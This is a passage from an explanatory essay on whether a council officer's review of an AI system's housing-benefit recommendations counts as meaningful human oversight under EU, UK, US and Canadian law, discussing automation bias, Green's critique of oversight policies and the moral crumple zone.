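| One seeded claim | 15 |
| Second review of a colleague's claim | 15 |
| Feedback from seeded claims, reviews and appeals | 10 |
| Total | 450 |

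This fills her seven and a half hours. She handles as many claims as she did at 15 minutes each, but spends three times as long on a doubtful claim as on a simple one. If the council had planned on 60 claims a day, it would need twice as many officers.

The extra seven and a half minutes per claim cost £2.50 at £20 an hour. A wrongful refusal that costs the claimant £1,560 in rent support therefore costs as much as the extra time on 624 claims. A system with a 2% error rate gives wrong advice on about 12 of those claims, and the slower review covers its cost if it prevents one such refusal among them.

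The plan depends on how many claims are doubtful. If half of all claims were missing a fact or might be refused, the officer could finish only about 25 a day. The council would then have to hire more staff, let claimants wait longer, or spend less time on the simple claims, where it is most likely to miss an overpayment.

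## What does the law ask of the officer who signs?

The law generally requires the officer to make the decision herself, with the power, knowledge and time to reach a different result from the AI's. In Britain and the EU, her contribution also determines whether the data protection rules on automated decisions apply. They don't apply if she really decides the retired driver's housing-benefit claim, but if she only adds her name, the law may treat the refusal as an automated decision and give the claimant extra protection. Other rules, such as the EU's AI Act, apply in both cases.

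### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

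In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any organisation that puts a person at the end of the process. The case, C-634/21, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view she had no recourse, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA had made no decision.

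The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, and the ruling concerned contracts, so it does not directly settle cases where a public body runs its own system. But the Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection, and the same gap would open if a council's officers refused nearly everyone its system marked for refusal. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". A high acceptance rate alone would not prove strong reliance, so a claimant's lawyer would need evidence of how officers reached their decisions.

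### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. If the council were in the EU, the Act would probably cover its system.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The article calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that make recommendations for human decisions.

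Automation bias is easier to name than to prevent. In Skitka's experiment, students who were told to verify an aid's instructions followed about as many wrong ones as other students. An authority could comply on paper with a training slide about automation bias, but Article 14 requires more than that, namely effective oversight. It does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to open a file. The deployer must also monitor the system and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

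None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the council's and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

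The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

The Act exempts from its high-risk rules some Annex III systems that do not materially influence the outcome, such as those that perform a narrow preparatory task, but never those that profile people. The provider assesses whether its system is exempt and must document that assessment. In the housing case, the missing note caused the harm before anyone considered a recommendation, yet a supplier might argue that software which summarises a claimant's papers is only preparatory.

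### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The old Article 22 largely prohibited significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles allow such decisions in most cases if the organisation provides safeguards.

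Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there is such involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

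Article 22C does not protect a claimant if the officer's involvement in the decision was meaningful. The claimant may still appeal to a tribunal and use other data protection rights, but the council avoids the duties in Article 22C if it can show that the officer made the decision. If her involvement was not meaningful, the council may have broken the law without realising it. When a claim depends partly on medical evidence, the decision could then be unlawful whatever safeguards the council offered, unless it met one of the conditions in Article 22B.

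The Act does not define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
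- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before the organisation applies it to anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

The last criterion has a weakness. The data and factors behind the recommendation to refuse were six deposits and a form that listed only a pension. An officer could consider all of this carefully and never see the note on page four, because the system had not used it.

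Under the rules for councils, it is not enough that an officer has the chance to object. The same Act sets a rule for the intelligence services that is far easier to satisfy. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If a system sent out refusals at five o'clock unless an officer clicked "stop", those decisions would not count as entirely automated under this rule, even if she never looked.

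Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier advice from the regulator that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The advice also said that reviewers should feel confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

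Organisations often judge their own human oversight generously. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers called their recruitment tools decision support when, according to the regulator's evidence, often no one was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey, based on self-reports, in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs but only 67% reported significant checking.

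The test could still change. The regulator's guidance was a consultation draft, and in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called its products on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has chosen automated decisions in the public sector as one of its projects.

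### A duty to ask about the machine

The test in data protection law is whether a human took part in the decision. English public law also requires the decision-maker to know enough to decide. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this public law requirement should protect people when AI advises and an official makes the final decision.

The duty comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, in northern England. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. The new council had little time to select pupils, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

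Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage adequately without them.

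The housing officer could make both mistakes. She can easily tell from the summary whether he declared the £200, but the law requires her to decide what income he has under the scheme. To do that, she has to find out why his son sends the money. A phone call would be a reasonable step, and reading his form would be an even more obvious one.

Huq would extend the inquiry to the AI system itself. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should ask whether the system is suitable for the task and reliable enough. An authority that relies more heavily on the system needs to know more about it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making* likewise warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the quality of the information that shaped the decision.

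The courts have set a forgiving standard for such inquiries. In a 2014 case about the remains of King Richard III, judges held that an authority decides for itself how far to investigate, and breaches the duty only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whose view Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly. Huq replies that the standard can adapt, because once an authority depends on an AI system, facts about the system's reliability become central.

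This is a proposal for how courts should apply the duty, and a council could answer that it tested the system before buying it. But the duty may become stricter when more is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, describes a recent case that suggests a heavier duty of inquiry for some decisions to detain migrants. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) applies public law to the Home Office's tools for caseworkers, and objects that nobody had adequately assessed how the tools affect the quality of decisions.

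For a single refused claim, an appeal is usually more useful to the claimant than a Tameside argument, because the tribunal can look at the loan and decide the claim again. The duty to inquire matters more when the same untested system has influenced thousands of decisions.

### The United States and Canada

US federal policy depends less on whether a human makes the decision. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which classes AI as "high-impact", with or without human oversight, when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to services. It gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, operator training, human oversight and a route of appeal. Agencies can waive some of these practices. The memorandum does not directly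 bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance.

Canada's federal directive covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Before using such a system, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the result, which determines the level of human involvement. The directive also requires staff training and a way for people to challenge decisions.

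| Rule | Does it apply if the officer really decides? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Generally not, but a score can itself be the decision | No solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | A system that people can oversee, and competent people to do it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | No | Safeguards for decisions without meaningful human involvement |
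| Tameside duty | Yes | Reasonable steps to obtain the information needed; on Huq's argument, this includes the system's reliability |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the decision | Testing, assessment, oversight and appeals |
| Canada's directive | Yes | A published impact assessment, and a human decision at the two highest levels |

### Green's objection

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some required that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all three assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people have not shown. Studies had found that people often missed an algorithm's mistakes, and that their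 overrides could make decisions less accurate or less fair.

On this argument, an oversight rule can not only fail but also make a flawed tool acceptable. If a council proposed to let software with a 10% error rate refuse benefits by itself, councillors would probably object. They may approve the same software once the proposal adds "an officer makes the final decision", even if no one has checked how many of the errors she would catch. The promise of oversight then replaces a discussion of whether the council should use the software.

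Green wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before they use either. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If it relied on human oversight as a safeguard, it would also need evidence that people could provide that oversight. The agency could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification.

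For the housing system, the evidence could come from a trial on old claims. If officers working at the planned speed caught six of the system's ten errors and overturned few good recommendations, councillors could decide whether that was enough. If they caught only one, the council could no longer present the review as a serious safeguard.

Existing rules contain parts of this proposal. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight, though a description does not prove that the oversight works. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, proposes that British public bodies assess systems in advance, get authorisation for each specific use and audit them while they are running. Some approvals would expire automatically.

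The research supports Green's demand for evidence better than a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County were somewhat better than chance at spotting wrong labels, and law students using a court assistant caught most of its errors. These people could look at original records or cited pages. The results do not establish that an officer with a half-page summary would do as well, so her council would still have to test whether she could.

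Green's procedure has a drawback if agencies apply it only to new tools. Suppose officers without AI wrongly decide 12% of claims, and a pilot suggests that officers with AI would get 8% wrong. A council that spent two years proving the value of its oversight would keep the worse process for those two years. It should test its existing process in the same way, since that may also perform badly.

### The moral crumple zone

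In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The public, or an inquiry, holds the nearest operator responsible for a failure that person had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

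One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at a difficult moment.

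A later prosecution was less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and bore some blame. But Uber had given the driver the job of watching a car that usually needed no help, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

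Huq notes that legal responsibility for an AI-assisted decision stays with the public authority, so an officer in a benefits office does not bear it. She can still be blamed, for example in a disciplinary meeting or in a press statement that "a member of staff made the final decision". The record would show that she clicked "refuse", but not that she had seven and a half minutes, a summary that left out the note and a manager who questioned overrides.

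Rules meant to empower the officer can make this worse. The more firmly a policy states that she has full authority to depart from the advice, the easier it is to ask why she didn't. If she lacks the time or information to use that authority, it makes her more responsible without giving her much more control. A council could protect her by recording her workload, the software version and what the screen showed, along with her name.

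### What accuracy misses

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A claimant who disagrees with a decision needs someone who can listen to new facts and change the result. The retired driver can explain, "My son was paying me back," without understanding the software. An officer with the power to reconsider can act on that, even if she would not have noticed the problem on her own.

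Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes research on oversight for concentrating on the professional using the AI. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it. This partly supports human review, but it also sets a harder test, because even an excellent officer does little for a claimant who cannot find out the system's output about him or reach her by phone.

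Another purpose is to give reasons. A tribunal can examine an officer's statement that she treated the £200 as income because she found no evidence of a loan. The statement is useful only if that was her reason for the decision. If she accepted the recommendation first and wrote the reasons afterwards, or the AI wrote them, the letter may make the decision look better reasoned than it was.

There is also a democratic argument. Voters can remove councillors, councillors can question managers, and managers can direct officers. People may reasonably want someone in that chain to take responsibility for cutting off a pensioner's rent support. But accountability does not have to depend on one officer's click, because the councillors who approved the system and the managers who set the daily target made choices that affected every claim.

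Defenders can add that better designs, such as forced pauses or evidence that is quick to check, can improve poor review. Green leaves room for this by asking agencies to show that the improved review works. The two sides disagree most about what should happen before agencies have shown this. A defender would keep an imperfect reviewer because she may prevent some harm. Green would reply that without her the council might never have received permission to use the system.

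Both can be right about different systems. Removing the officer now from a system a council already uses would leave claimants with less protection, but a council that has not yet bought one should not do so just because an officer will review its recommendations.

### What she can know in the time available

The officer has 15 minutes for each claim, or seven and a half if the council raises her target to 60 a day. Under the legal duties and the arguments about them, she is expected to know several different kinds of things.

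| What she needs to know | Can she find out while handling the claim? | Who else has to act? |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wrote | Yes, in 15 minutes, if she opens the form | The designer, who should put it on the screen |
| Why the son sends £200 | Often, by phone | The manager, who should allow time for calls |
| What the summary omitted | Only by reading the original papers | The council, which can test summaries against full files |
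| How often the system is wrong on such claims | No | The council and the supplier, who can measure it |
| Whether she relies on it too much | Hardly, because she rarely hears about her mistakes | The council, which can use seeded claims and second reviews |

The first two rows support the defenders of human review, because an officer with 15 minutes can hear the claimant's side and give her own reasons without any expertise in AI. The last two support Green. Suppose the council checked a random sample of 500 claims and found ten wrong recommendations. The estimated error rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. At 15 minutes each, those checks would take the officer 125 hours, or nearly 17 working days.

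No officer can make that inquiry while deciding a claim, but the council can make it once, repeat it when the software changes and give every officer the results. If courts accept Huq's argument, the duty to ask about the system should fall mainly on the council, and the officer should be responsible for the facts of each claim.

With a target of 60 claims, the officer can check only 27 files fully and must decide the other 33 after about a minute with each summary. She has the authority to change all 60 outcomes and may have excellent training, but the criteria in the regulator's draft guidance apply to each decision, and it would be hard to argue that one minute with a summary satisfies them. By setting that target, the council may have turned more than half its "human" decisions into solely automated ones, even though the software is unchanged and the officer's name is still on every letter.
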